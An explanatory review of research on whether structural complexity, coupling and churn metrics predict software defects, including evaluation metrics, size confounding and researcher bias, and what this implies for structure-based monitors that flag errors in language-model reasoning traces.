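# Do structural complexity metrics predict software defects, and what does the record imply for monitors of model reasoning?

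## What do structural metrics measure, and what is a reasoning monitor?

Software defect prediction is the practice of estimating which parts of a program contain mistakes before anyone has found them. Researchers have worked on it for about fifty years, and much of their work assumes that the structure of code shows where its mistakes are, without anyone reading what the code says. Watson and McCabe (1996) write in *Structured Testing*, a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that more complex code is, other things being equal, more likely to contain errors. They argue that this is partly because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once and are more likely to make mistakes when code requires more. Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to AI systems. They turn a model's written reasoning, or its internal computation, into a graph and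 try to predict the model's errors from the graph's structure.

A defect (or fault, or bug) is a mistake in the code that can make the program behave wrongly. A module is the unit that a prediction is about. Depending on the study, it can be a function, a class (data grouped with the functions that work on it), a file, or a binary (a compiled file that the computer runs). A structural metric is a number computed from a module's form, such as its branches, links or depth, and not from what the module does.

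A defect predictor takes metrics as input and returns a guess about which modules are defective. Researchers usually fit it to modules whose defects they already know. Basili, Briand and Melo (1995), in *A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators*, fitted a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = C_0 + C_1X_1 + C_2X_2 + \dots + C_nX_n$$

Here π is the probability that testing finds a fault in a class, each X is a metric, and each C is a weight fitted to past data. A cut-off turns the probability into a yes-or-no prediction. Abou Assi (2015), in *Investigating the Impact of Metric Aggregation Techniques on Defect Prediction*, classifies a file as defective when the probability exceeds 0.5.

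### Cyclomatic complexity

*A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976) introduced the most widely used structural metric for code. Testing took about half of development time, and companies tried to keep modules testable by limiting their length, to 50 lines at IBM and two pages at TRW. McCabe's counterexample was a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive IF-THEN constructs. Each construct doubles the number of paths through the code, giving 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million. The program meets IBM's limit, but only a tiny fraction of its paths would ever be tested.

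So McCabe wanted a number that follows the paths and ignores the length. Counting every path does not work, because a program with a loop can have infinitely many. McCabe counted a basic set instead: the smallest number of paths that, in combination, generate all the others. This is the cyclomatic complexity, and it comes straight from the program's control-flow graph, in which each node is a statement or block of statements and each edge is a possible transfer of control from one to the next:

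$$V(G) = E - N + 2P$$

E is the number of edges, N is the number of nodes, and P is the number of separate pieces in the graph. P is 1 for a single function. For a main program with two subroutines, P is 3, and the formula gives the sum of their three complexities.

Watson and McCabe work through a small function with one "if" and one loop, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, m and n. Laid out as a table, its control-flow graph looks like this:

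| Node | What happens there | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 1 |
| 1 | If n is larger than m | 2 if true, 5 if false |
| 2, 3, 4 | Swap m and n (three assignments) | 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | End of the "if" | 6 |
| 6 | r = remainder of m divided by n | 7 |
| 7 | While r is not zero | 8 if true, 11 if false |
| 8, 9, 10 | m = n; n = r; r = the new remainder | 9, 10, back to 7 |
| 11 | End of the loop | 12 |
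| 12 | Return n | 13 |
| 13 | Exit | none |

The graph has 14 nodes. One edge leads out of every node except the exit, and a second leads out of each of the two decisions, at nodes 1 and 7, which makes 13 + 2 = 15 edges. The complexity is therefore 15 − 14 + 2 = 3.

The three stands for three basic paths. One skips both the swap and the loop, one makes the swap and skips the loop, and one skips the swap and goes round the loop once. Any other run is a sum of these, edge by edge. Take a run that makes the swap and then loops twice: it equals the swap path, minus two of the path that skips everything, plus two of the loop path. (The edge into the loop, from node 7 to node 8, occurs 0, 0 and 1 times in those three, and 0 − 0 + 2 gives the two passes.)

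In practice, people count decisions instead of drawing the graph, because McCabe proved that the complexity equals the number of decisions plus one. The function above, with two decisions, scores 3, and the program with 25 IFs scores 26. A compound condition such as "if A and B" counts as two decisions. Adding a hundred plain assignments to a function adds a hundred nodes and a hundred edges, so the score doesn't change. In that formal sense complexity is independent of size, though real functions with more branches tend to be longer.

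McCabe had programmers compute the complexity score as they wrote and split or redo any module that exceeded 10. He called 10 a reasonable limit, "but not magical", and exempted long case statements, which choose one of many independent options. Such exemptions later caused trouble. Watson and McCabe describe a developer who reported a "modified" score, the complexity divided by the number of branches in such statements. Adding a ten-way branch that did nothing was enough to lower a module's modified score from 90 to 10.

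By 1996, people used cyclomatic complexity in two ways. The first was to set the number of tests for a function, and Watson and McCabe's recommended number, three for Euclid's algorithm, follows from the mathematics. The second was as a guide to where the errors are, which the mathematics doesn't support and which therefore needs evidence from real programs.

### Halstead's counts, class metrics and churn

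Halstead's measures, from 1977, are based on counts of a module's operators (such as a plus sign) and operands (variables and constants). One measure, "volume", is the total count multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct operators and operands. Other formulas use the same counts to estimate difficulty and effort. Halstead's and McCabe's metrics both apply to single functions, but defect records often exist only for whole files. Abou Assi describes the common fix, which is to add up the values of all the functions in a file.

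Object-oriented programs needed different metrics because much of their design lies in how classes relate. A class can use another class's functions (called methods) or variables, and can inherit them from a parent class. In 1991 Chidamber and Kemerer proposed six metrics for classes in *Towards a Metrics Suite for Object Oriented Design*. The definitions below, and the reasons for expecting each metric to be associated with faults, mostly follow the versions that Basili and colleagues adapted for C++.

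| Metric | What it counts for one class | Why more might mean more faults |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling between objects | Other classes whose methods or variables it uses | Changes elsewhere can break it |
| Weighted methods per class | Its methods, each weighted by complexity | There is more in it to get wrong |
| Depth of inheritance tree | Levels of ancestors above it | It inherits many definitions written elsewhere |
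| Number of children | Classes that inherit directly from it | It has to work in more contexts |
| Response for a class | Methods that a message to it can set off, including other classes' | Testing and debugging get harder |
| Lack of cohesion in methods | Pairs of methods with no variable in common, minus pairs that share one (never below zero) | It may bundle things that belong apart |

These definitions are less settled than they look in a table. Chidamber and Kemerer's 1991 definition of coupling excludes links that come from inheritance. Some later versions count both the classes a given class uses and the classes that use it, which matches the general sense of coupling. The same class can therefore get different coupling scores from different tools. The weights in "weighted methods" are also open to choice. Basili and colleagues set them all to one because any other choice would have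 been somewhat arbitrary, and the metric then becomes a count of methods.

Churn measures how much a module's code has changed over a period, and it comes from the project's version history. Nagappan and Ball, in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), compared two versions of each binary with a file-comparison tool. They counted added and changed lines together as churned lines, counted deleted lines separately, and divided both by the binary's total lines. A binary of 1,000 lines with 150 added or changed and 40 deleted scores 0.15 for churned lines and 0.04 for deleted lines. They also recorded how many separate changes programmers made and for how many weeks the files were open for editing. Churn is not strictly a structural metric, since two identical files can have different churn, but it offers another way to predict defects from data that is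 equally easy to collect.

Programmers still use the code metrics as their inventors hoped. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the McCabe, Halstead, and Chidamber and Kemerer measures as early-warning signals that show teams which modules most need review.

### Structure-based monitors

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer. It is rarely linear. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) lists verification, self-reflection and backtracking among the behaviours of current reasoning models. The paper represents a trace as a reasoning graph, in which the nodes are steps and the edges are relations between them, such as "follows from" or "repeats". A structure-based monitor is a classifier that uses the shape of such a graph, or of the model's internal computation, to flag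 likely errors.

The simplest version uses a single number, the failed-step fraction, which Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) define in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* as the share of steps that lie on abandoned branches. If a model takes 20 steps and 5 of them are on abandoned branches, the fraction is 0.25. An abandoned step need not contain an error, and a trace with no abandoned steps can still end in a wrong answer. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, give a neural network the whole graph, with each step's position and links and the type and strength of every link, but none of the text. Another language model has to read the steps to draw the links, whereas McCabe's graph follows from the code by fixed rules.

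Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, instead examine what happens inside the model. For each reasoning step, they build a graph of which internal features influenced which others and, eventually, the output. They compare this graph to an execution trace, the record of what a program did as it ran, and hypothesize that correct and incorrect steps have different "structural fingerprints".

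Other monitors evaluate the meaning of a trace. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models reads a trace and flags defects in individual steps, which is closer to code review than to code metrics. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) represent traces as trees in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* and regard the structural approach as a complement to such methods.

A structure-based monitor can help choose among answers. A model attempts the same question many times, and the monitor picks the attempt with the lowest risk of error; Feng and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per problem. A monitor can also flag errors as they occur. Zhao and colleagues envision a developer with full access to a model who wants to find the step where its reasoning went wrong. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) suggests stopping a run early, making the model plan again, or aiming extra verification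 at suspicious traces. People could also use the same scores to decide which traces to check. Basili and colleagues made a similar case for predicting faults in code, arguing that testing every part of a large system equally hard costs too much.

A monitor that chooses among 64 attempts at one question only has to rank them against each other. Its scores must also be comparable across easy and hard questions if it is used to flag errors in general or to fill a reviewer's queue.

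### How to score a predictor

Suppose a monitor examines 100 traces, of which 20 end in a wrong answer. It flags 25 as risky. (With 100 modules, 20 of them defective, the arithmetic is the same.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Right answer | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The monitor classifies 15 + 70 = 85 traces correctly, an accuracy of 85%. That is only five percentage points better than the majority baseline, a predictor that always gives the more common answer. Here the baseline would label every trace as right and score 80%.

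Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Flagging everything would give perfect recall but poor precision, so researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is 0.67 for the wrong answers and 0.90 for the right ones, where precision is 70/75 and recall is 70/80. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.78, and it gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. The majority baseline has an F1 of 0 on the wrong answers and 0.89 on the right ones, so its macro F1 is 0.44.

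AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The monitor flags only the bad case in 15 × 70 = 1,050 of them and only the good case in 5 × 10 = 50. The other 500 are ties, which count half, so AUROC is (1,050 + 250) / 1,600, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does the majority baseline, since it gives every case the same score. Most real predictors give graded scores, and AUROC then measures the quality of the whole ranking without a cut-off.

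A classifier's accuracy should be compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. Jiang and colleagues built their data sets from 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, so the baseline is 50%. *Unveiling Hybrid Cyclomatic Complexity* (Cernău, Dioșan and Șerban, 2025) uses one data set for defect prediction in which 211 of 1,151 files had reported bugs, so the baseline is 82%. An accuracy of 75% would be respectable on the first but worse than always predicting "no bugs" on the second. In one of Zhao and colleagues' data sets, where models evaluate logical expressions, only 0.2% of steps are wrong, so a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate.

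Precision also falls when bad cases are rare, and AUROC does not show this. If the monitor in the table kept the same recall and false alarm rate in a setting where 0.2% of cases are bad, its AUROC would still be 0.81, but its precision would drop from 60% to about 1%. Out of 10,000 cases, 20 would be bad, and the monitor would catch 15 of them and raise about 1,250 false alarms.

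## Do complexity and coupling predict defects within one project?

Within a single project, complexity and coupling predict defects, often well enough to help a team decide where to look first. This is the easiest setting for structural metrics because the same programmers wrote both the code used to train the predictor and the code used to test it.

Abou Assi's study of 12 releases of Eclipse, Ant and jEdit, three open-source programming tools, is typical. A commercial program computed 12 metrics for every function, including its length and its McCabe and Halstead scores. Abou Assi combined these into file-level metrics in nine ways, such as the sum, the average and the median, and discarded those of the resulting 108 that largely duplicated others. Abou Assi then fitted a logistic regression to predict from the remaining metrics whether bug records showed a defect reported in each file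 after the release.

The test was ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the files at random into ten equal parts, fits the model to nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. Abou Assi ran this procedure ten times and averaged the AUROC. Plain sums predicted defects better than the other eight ways of combining functions, and using all nine together did not significantly improve on sums alone.

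Cross-validation somewhat overstates how well a model would predict defects in practice, because the model learns from defects reported after the release, which a team doesn't have when the release goes out. Training on one release and predicting the next is a stricter test. Hall, Beecham and colleagues, in *A Systematic Literature Review on Fault Prediction Performance in Software Engineering*, reviewed 208 studies from 2000 to 2010 and found mixed results for this kind of test. One team's predictors worked well from release to release, while another's got worse on later releases.

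Some studies had no proper test. Hall and colleagues excluded 41 of the 208 studies for only reporting correlations or for scoring a model on the same data used to fit it. They excluded another for tuning its model on the test set, which may be why the model reached 100% accuracy.

### Class metrics in eight student projects

Basili and colleagues ran an early test of Chidamber and Kemerer's class metrics. In autumn 1994, eight teams of graduate students at the University of Maryland each wrote the same C++ system for an imaginary video rental business. Experienced professionals tested all eight systems, and the researchers recorded which classes the students changed to fix the faults. Of the 180 classes, 58 had at least one fault.

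Basili and colleagues first examined each metric alone. Coupling, depth of inheritance and response for a class were all clearly linked to faults in the expected direction. Coupling to one more class raised a class's odds of a fault by about 15%, and one more level of inheritance raised them by about 60%. The number of methods had a weaker link, which was clear only in some groups of classes, such as those that students had written from scratch or changed heavily. They suggest that a class's internal complexity matters little if students reuse the class unchanged.

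The other two metrics did not relate to faults as expected. Lack of cohesion had no significant link to faults, partly because most classes scored at or near the minimum of zero. Classes with more children had fewer faults. Basili and colleagues attribute this to reuse, because students had more often reused such classes without changing them, and reused code had fewer faults.

They then combined the useful metrics in one model and compared it with a model based on traditional code metrics.

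| | Class metrics | Code metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Classes flagged, out of 180 | 80 | 112 |
| Faulty classes flagged, out of 58 | 48 | 51 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Faults in the flagged classes, out of 268 | 250 | 231 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 62% |

With the class metrics, a team could cover 93% of the faults by inspecting 44% of the classes. Predicting the most common label for every class would be 68% accurate, which is more accurate than the code metrics. This comparison is slightly unfair to the code metrics because Basili and colleagues gave more weight to classes with many faults, which pushes a model to flag more classes.

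These figures probably overstate how well the models predict defects, because Basili and colleagues scored both models on the same 180 classes they had fitted them to. By Hall and colleagues' standard, this is not yet prediction. The comparison is also uneven, because the class model included how much of each class the students had reused, which is not a structural metric, and the code model did not. Some of the class metrics' lead may therefore come from reuse.

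For the code model, Basili and colleagues started from 35 metrics, including lines of code and cyclomatic complexity. An automatic selection procedure dropped both of these and kept three others: the deepest nesting of statements, the number of function declarations and the number of function calls. Other combinations of metrics were about as accurate.

### Does it matter which metrics go in?

In 2007 Tim Menzies, Jeremy Greenwald and Art Frank found much the same on NASA's code. They started with about three dozen metrics in seven data sets and dropped every metric that did not improve the predictions. Menzies recounts in *Retrospective* (2025) that only two or three metrics survived in each data set, and none survived in a majority of them. They found no evidence, for example, that Halstead's metrics beat lines of code. But several metrics together predicted defects better than any single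 one, and much better than the baselines of the time. Menzies concludes that static code metrics that may be weak individually can be strong in combination.

This is useful for defect prediction but rather discouraging for theories about why code goes wrong. If McCabe had been right that the number of paths makes code hard to get right, we would expect cyclomatic complexity to survive in most projects. Instead, many metrics seem to pick up the same broad difference between modules, so almost any handful of them would be enough for prediction. Size is the obvious candidate for that difference, although Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, found that across 23 systems it consistently acted as a mediator for only one of seven class metrics, coupling.

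In 2025, Cernău and colleagues tested whether a class's complexity should include the complexity it inherits from its parents. They trained one classifier on the sum of the class's own and inherited complexity, and another on the two as separate numbers, with the same cohesion and inheritance metrics in both. The classifiers performed similarly, which is consistent with the findings above.

Menzies, Greenwald and Frank published their data and scripts and invited others to beat their results. Many tried, and by 2016 their paper had more citations per month than any other in software engineering. Menzies, Milton and colleagues (2010) reported in *Defect prediction from static code features* that improvements in data mining were not leading to better defect predictors. Menzies now thinks that researchers have overused the old data, and he changed the editorial policy of the journal *Automated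 Software Engineering* so that it rejects papers based on that data without review.

Hall and colleagues tried to compare metrics across 208 studies. Only 36 reported enough about their methods and context, and 19 of those gave results that could be put on a common scale, covering 206 models. Models that used only static code metrics, mostly complexity, did relatively poorly. Models that used only class metrics did better, and models that used only lines of code did about as well as the class-metric models. The best models combined several kinds of information, such as code metrics, change history and the text of the code.

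Hall and colleagues compare the results side by side because the studies were too different to pool. More than half of the models used data from Eclipse. One of the studies with the best results used data with an unusually large share of faulty modules, which makes high precision easier to reach. Differences between kinds of metrics in this comparison may therefore reflect differences between the projects or the researchers.

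### How much depends on who does the study?

Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher bias*, tried to separate these influences. They collected 600 results from 42 studies and converted them all to one score, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP is the number of defective modules that the predictor flags, FP is the number of sound modules it flags, FN is the number of defective modules it doesn't flag, and TN is the number of sound modules it doesn't flag. A perfect predictor scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The example monitor from the previous section, with 15 correct flags, 10 false alarms, 5 misses and 70 correct passes, scores 0.58.

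They then measured how much of the variance in these scores was associated with each of four factors: the research group, the data set, the metrics and the classifier (the algorithm that turns metrics into predictions). The research group accounted for 31.0%, the data set for 11.2% and the metrics for 5.2%. The classifier accounted for only 1.3%, although most of the experiments had set out to compare classifiers.

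Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on “Researcher Bias”*, objected that the factors are too strongly associated for this analysis to separate their effects. Of the 23 research groups, 13 had used only one family of data sets. Nine of those had used only NASA data, which comes with a single family of metrics. If a group always uses the same data and metrics, we can't tell which of the three is responsible for its results. The method of analysis adds to the problem by assigning any shared variance to whichever factor comes first in the model. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tried all 24 possible orders and found that research group and data set each looked more important when they came earlier.

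To avoid this problem, they looked only at results on Eclipse, where different groups had used different metrics. There the choice of metrics mattered more than the research group. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors’ Reply to “Comments on ‘Researcher Bias’”*, replied that this leaves out 79% of the results and 16 of the 23 groups. They repeated the analysis on the larger set of NASA results, and the research group was again associated with much more of the variance than the classifier was. The table gives the share of variance associated with each factor in the three analyses.

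| | All results | NASA only | Eclipse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 600 | 351 | 126 |
| Number of research groups | 23 | 14 | 7 |
| Research group | 31.0% | 21.2% | 3.6% |
| Metrics | 5.2% | Same for all | 17.8% |
| Classifier | 1.3% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

The objection is largely right about the 31%. Metrics vary in only one of the two subsets, Eclipse, and there they account for about five times as much variance as the research group does. Every group used the same metrics on the NASA data, so those results can't show whether groups matter more than metrics. But the research group accounts for 21% of the variance in the NASA results, and the choice of metrics can't explain that. Some of it may come from the choice of data, since the NASA family includes more than a dozen data sets. The rest presumably comes from things that papers often describe poorly, such as how a team cleans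 its data, tunes its algorithms and sets its cut-offs. Menzies notes that, by tuning alone, a graduate student with enough computing power can change the conclusions of such a study in an afternoon.

Comparisons between papers are therefore weak evidence about which metric predicts defects better. If one team reports an AUROC of 0.80 with coupling and another reports 0.74 with cyclomatic complexity, the gap could easily come from the teams or the projects. Having one team test both metrics on the same modules is much better, though that team may still be more skilled with one method than with the other. Shepperd and colleagues recommend joint studies by several groups, and blind analysis, in which the people analysing the results don't know which method produced them.

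*Evaluating defect prediction approaches* (D'Ambros, Lanza and Robbes, 2011) compared several families of defect predictors on the same five open-source systems, using five years of data. One family used code metrics such as coupling and complexity. Others used past changes to a file, its previous defects, or how complex the changes had been. Two new families used how the code metrics had changed from one fortnight to the next.

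D'Ambros and colleagues scored each family of metrics on whether it could tell defective modules from sound ones, whether it ranked the modules with the most defects first, and whether it still did so after accounting for how much code a reviewer would have to read. Some families did better than others by statistically significant margins, but the results only partly held up on other systems or with other learning algorithms. Even one team using the same data therefore found no stable answer to which kind of metric is best.

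### Predictors that read the code

All of these metrics discard the content of the code, which a predictor could use. Hall and colleagues' review includes two studies by Mizuno and colleagues that applied a spam filter to source code. The filter learned which pieces of text tend to appear in faulty modules, and it did relatively well compared with models built on metrics. Language models can go much further, since they can often infer what a function is meant to do and detect that it does something else.

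If a language model reads the code, complexity and coupling may add nothing, because the branches and calls are already in the code. They could still help if the model is given only one file at a time, since some versions of coupling depend on how the rest of the system uses that file. A direct test would run the same language model on the same held-out modules with and without the metrics, and also score the metrics alone. Menzies cites a review of 229 software engineering papers that used large language models, only 13 of which compared them with any other approach. Papers without such a comparison can't show whether hand-made metrics have become redundant, and Menzies argues that older methods are sometimes both better and faster.

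The within-project evidence supports using structural metrics to rank modules for testing and review if a team has a good record of its own past bugs. It does not show that lowering a metric would remove defects, since ranking needs only an association. In the Maryland projects, a class with many children was less likely to have a fault, probably because students had reused it unchanged. A predictor can use that pattern in those projects, but the pattern gives no reason to expect that adding children to a faulty class would fix it.

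## How much of what complexity metrics predict is only size?

Size accounts for most of the link between complexity metrics and defects. When researchers compare modules of similar length, cyclomatic complexity predicts little, and most class metrics predict much less than they do when length isn't controlled for. Some coupling measures lose less of their predictive power. The implications for the metrics depend partly on whether length causes complexity or the reverse, which correlations alone can't show.

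### How closely do complexity and size go together?

Cyclomatic complexity can overlap almost entirely with size. In *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system*, Hopkins and Hatton (2019) studied the NAG library, a collection of mathematical routines in Fortran with about 30 years of defect records. Across its 3,659 subroutines, the number of executable lines was about 3.96 times the cyclomatic complexity, or roughly one decision every four lines. The adjusted R² was 0.925, meaning that cyclomatic complexity accounted for about 92.5% of the variance in the number of lines, after a small correction for the number of variables. Hopkins and Hatton compare the two metrics to noisy readings of the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Centigrade.

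The R² of 0.925 is somewhat inflated because Hopkins and Hatton forced the line through zero. This makes R² measure the improvement over predicting zero lines for every subroutine, rather than over predicting the average, as the usual R² does. Suppose subroutines averaged 100 lines and a complexity of 25, with standard deviations of 20 and 5, and the two were unrelated. A line through zero would still have an R² of 0.92. Real subroutines vary much more than this, which reduces the inflation. If the standard deviation of size in the NAG library is at least as large as the mean of 73 lines, the usual R² is at least 0.85.

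Neither complexity nor executable lines predicted the number of defects well. With the same kind of fit, complexity had an R² of 0.195 and executable lines had 0.200. We would expect nearly equal scores from two metrics that are almost interchangeable.

Martin Shepperd criticised cyclomatic complexity on similar grounds in 1988. *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2015) summarises the argument that, without a clear definition of complexity, a complexity metric is bound to measure some aspect of size, because any count of a program's elements counts part of the program. Cyclomatic complexity counts decisions, and a longer program has room for more of them.

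Landman and colleagues extended Shepperd's table of published correlations between size and complexity to 33 papers, most of which reported an R² above 0.5. They then measured 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions and found only a moderate correlation. For the C functions, R² was 0.43 (corrected from 0.44 in Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues' *Corrigendum*, 2017), so size explains less than half of the variance in complexity. Longer functions vary more in complexity. A 300-line function might fill in a table and contain no decision points, or it might contain 80. Landman and colleagues conclude that the correlation is too weak to make complexity redundant.

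Landman, Vinju and Serebrenik (2014), who studied only Java, suggest that earlier studies found so much more overlap mainly because of aggregation. Many studies add up the lines and the complexity of all the functions in a file. Every function adds a few lines and at least one point of complexity, so a file with more functions has more of both.

Adding up function values to get file totals can create a strong correlation between size and complexity where there was none. Suppose the two are unrelated across functions, which average 10 lines and a complexity of 2.5, with standard deviations equal to those averages. If files average 20 functions, with a standard deviation of 20, the file totals have a correlation of 0.95. Averaging can have a similar effect. Landman and colleagues list a 1984 study that found no correlation across 517 pieces of code. The study sorted the code into five groups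 by size, averaged the complexity in each group, and reported an R² of 0.94 from the five points.

Taking logarithms also strengthens the correlation. On the original scale, a few very long functions can dominate the fit. On a log scale, going from 10 lines to 20 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so the correlation measures whether functions that are some percentage longer tend to be some percentage more complex. One study in Landman and colleagues' table reports an R² of 0.87 on a log scale for about 694,000 files of C code, though using file totals probably accounts for part of that.

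So Hopkins and Hatton's near-identity between complexity and size does not hold for functions in general. But most defect predictors work on files or classes, where the two usually overlap heavily. The weaker correlation across single functions doesn't remove that overlap from a predictor that uses file totals.

### Holding size constant

A weak correlation with size leaves room for complexity to predict something that size doesn't, but the leftover variation may have nothing to do with defects. Partial correlation tests this directly. Fit one line that predicts complexity from size and another that predicts defects from size, then correlate the errors of the two. The result tells us whether modules that are unusually complex for their length also have unusually many defects for their length. There is a shortcut that needs only the three ordinary correlations:

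$$r_{CD\cdot S} = \frac{r_{CD} - r_{CS}\,r_{DS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CS}^2)(1-r_{DS}^2)}}$$

C is complexity, D is defects and S is size. Suppose complexity and size each have a correlation of 0.5 with defects, and 0.9 with each other:

$$r_{CD\cdot S} = \frac{0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1-0.81)(1-0.25)}} = \frac{0.05}{0.377} \approx 0.13$$

Before controlling for size, complexity accounts for 25% of the variance in defects. After controlling for size, it accounts for less than 2% of the variance that size does not explain. If the correlation between complexity and size were 0.66 (an R² of 0.43), the partial correlation between complexity and defects, controlling for size, would be 0.26.

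When complexity and size overlap heavily, a small error in a measured correlation can greatly change the partial correlation. If the measured correlation between complexity and defects had been 0.55 instead of 0.50, the partial correlation would have been 0.26 instead of 0.13, and at 0.45 it would have been zero. A study therefore needs many modules to estimate the partial correlation well, and many studies in this field are small.

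Some researchers instead divide complexity by the number of lines. In *Revisiting the Debate* (2022), Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues examined about 730,000 Java methods from 47 projects and found that this does not remove the influence of size. For example, a four-line method with no decisions has a complexity of 1, or 0.25 per line, while a 40-line method with five decisions has a complexity of 6, or 0.15 per line. Short methods therefore tend to have higher complexity per line.

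### Class metrics in a telecommunications system

El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel made size a central issue for defect prediction in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (1999; journal version 2001). They argued that earlier studies had tested each class metric alone and so could not separate its effect from that of size. In data from the Maryland student projects, for example, the coupling metrics that correlated more with size also tended to be more strongly associated with faults.

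One example uses 220 imaginary classes, half with high coupling and half with low. Coupling seems strongly related to defects until we separate the large classes from the small ones.

| | High coupling: faulty classes | Low coupling: faulty classes |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| Large classes | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Small classes | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

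Among classes of similar size, coupling makes no difference to defects. It looked important only because most of the large classes had high coupling and most of the small ones did not.

To see whether this happens in real code, El Emam and colleagues studied 174 classes from a C++ framework for telecommunications software. Fourteen programmers had written the classes, and a company was reusing them in commercial switching software. The developers traced failures that users reported in the field to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. El Emam and colleagues measured Chidamber and Kemerer's six metrics and four others, but dropped three of the ten because almost every class scored zero on them.

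They fitted two logistic regressions for most of the remaining metrics, one with the metric alone and one with the metric and lines of code. The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1.74 means that a class one standard deviation higher on the metric has 1.74 times the odds of a fault, and a ratio of 1 means no link.

| Metric | Correlation with size | Odds ratio, metric alone | Odds ratio, size held constant |
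|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Response for a class | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added by a subclass | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Coupling between objects | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion in methods | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Average parameters per method | 0.27 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Depth of inheritance tree | 0.10 | 0.94 | Not tested |

Before controlling for size, the first four metrics were clearly linked with faults, much as in earlier studies. Lack of cohesion was borderline, and the last two metrics had no link. After controlling for size, no metric had a statistically significant link with faults, while a one-standard-deviation increase in size multiplied the odds of a fault by between 1.9 and 2.8. El Emam and colleagues weighted each method by its cyclomatic complexity, so the first row is also a test of McCabe's metric, summed over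 each class.

Log transforms did not change the result, and neither did adding the identity of the main programmer, which El Emam and colleagues knew for 159 of the classes. They also found no sign that the metrics worked better or worse in large classes than in small ones.

Still, 174 classes is a small sample for estimating these effects. The reported p-values imply that, after controlling for size, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 0.3 to 1.8 for the response-for-a-class metric and about 0.7 to 1.5 for coupling. Both intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no effect, but the interval for coupling also includes the original estimate of 1.39. The study gives good reason to distrust the uncontrolled figures, but much weaker reason to think that the true effects are zero.

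El Emam and colleagues found some exceptions in other people's data. In the Maryland projects, the number of methods that a subclass adds still predicted faults in a model that included size. In a real-time telecommunications system with 32 classes, six design metrics, such as the number of attributes or states in a class, were still linked to the number of defects. They call their own result "not the last word" and ask other researchers to reanalyse their data with size included.

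### Is size a confounder or a mediator?

In *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, William Evanco (2003) objects to treating size as a confounder. A confounder is a third factor that influences both the metric and the outcome and so makes them move together, which means that size would have to come causally before the metric. Evanco argues that it does not, because we can't measure size any earlier than many of the class metrics. For example, a designer can decide which classes will use which others before anyone has written code.

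If the design comes first, size may be a mediator, a factor through which the design affects defects. Suppose a designer makes one class connect to ten others. The programmer has to write code for each connection, which makes the class longer and creates more chances for mistakes. Coupling then causes defects partly by increasing size, and holding size constant removes that part of the real effect from the estimate.

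The correlations from the earlier example fit both accounts. A regression of defects on complexity and size gives each a weight of 0.26, with all three measured in standard deviations. (This is larger than the partial correlation because it describes a full standard deviation of change in complexity, which is rare among modules of the same length.) If size is a mediator, raising complexity by one standard deviation raises defects by 0.26 directly. It also raises size by 0.9, which adds another 0.9 × 0.26 = 0.24, for a total effect of 0.50. If size is a confounder, the total effect of complexity is only 0.26, and the other 0.24 appears in the data because long modules are both more complex and more defective.

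We cannot determine which account is right by analyzing the same three correlations further. We need either to know how programmers came to write the code or to run an experiment that changes one factor but not the other.

Evanco's argument from measurement is weaker than it looks, because two things need not arise in the order in which we can measure them. The amount of work a class has to do is often settled before anyone designs the class, and more work can increase both coupling and length. Lines of code are then an imperfect measure of that earlier cause, so controlling for them is reasonable even though nobody can count them at the design stage. Both accounts are probably partly true for most modules. Reasoning traces raise the same problem with length, because a hard question can make a trace both longer and more branched, and abandoned branches also add length.

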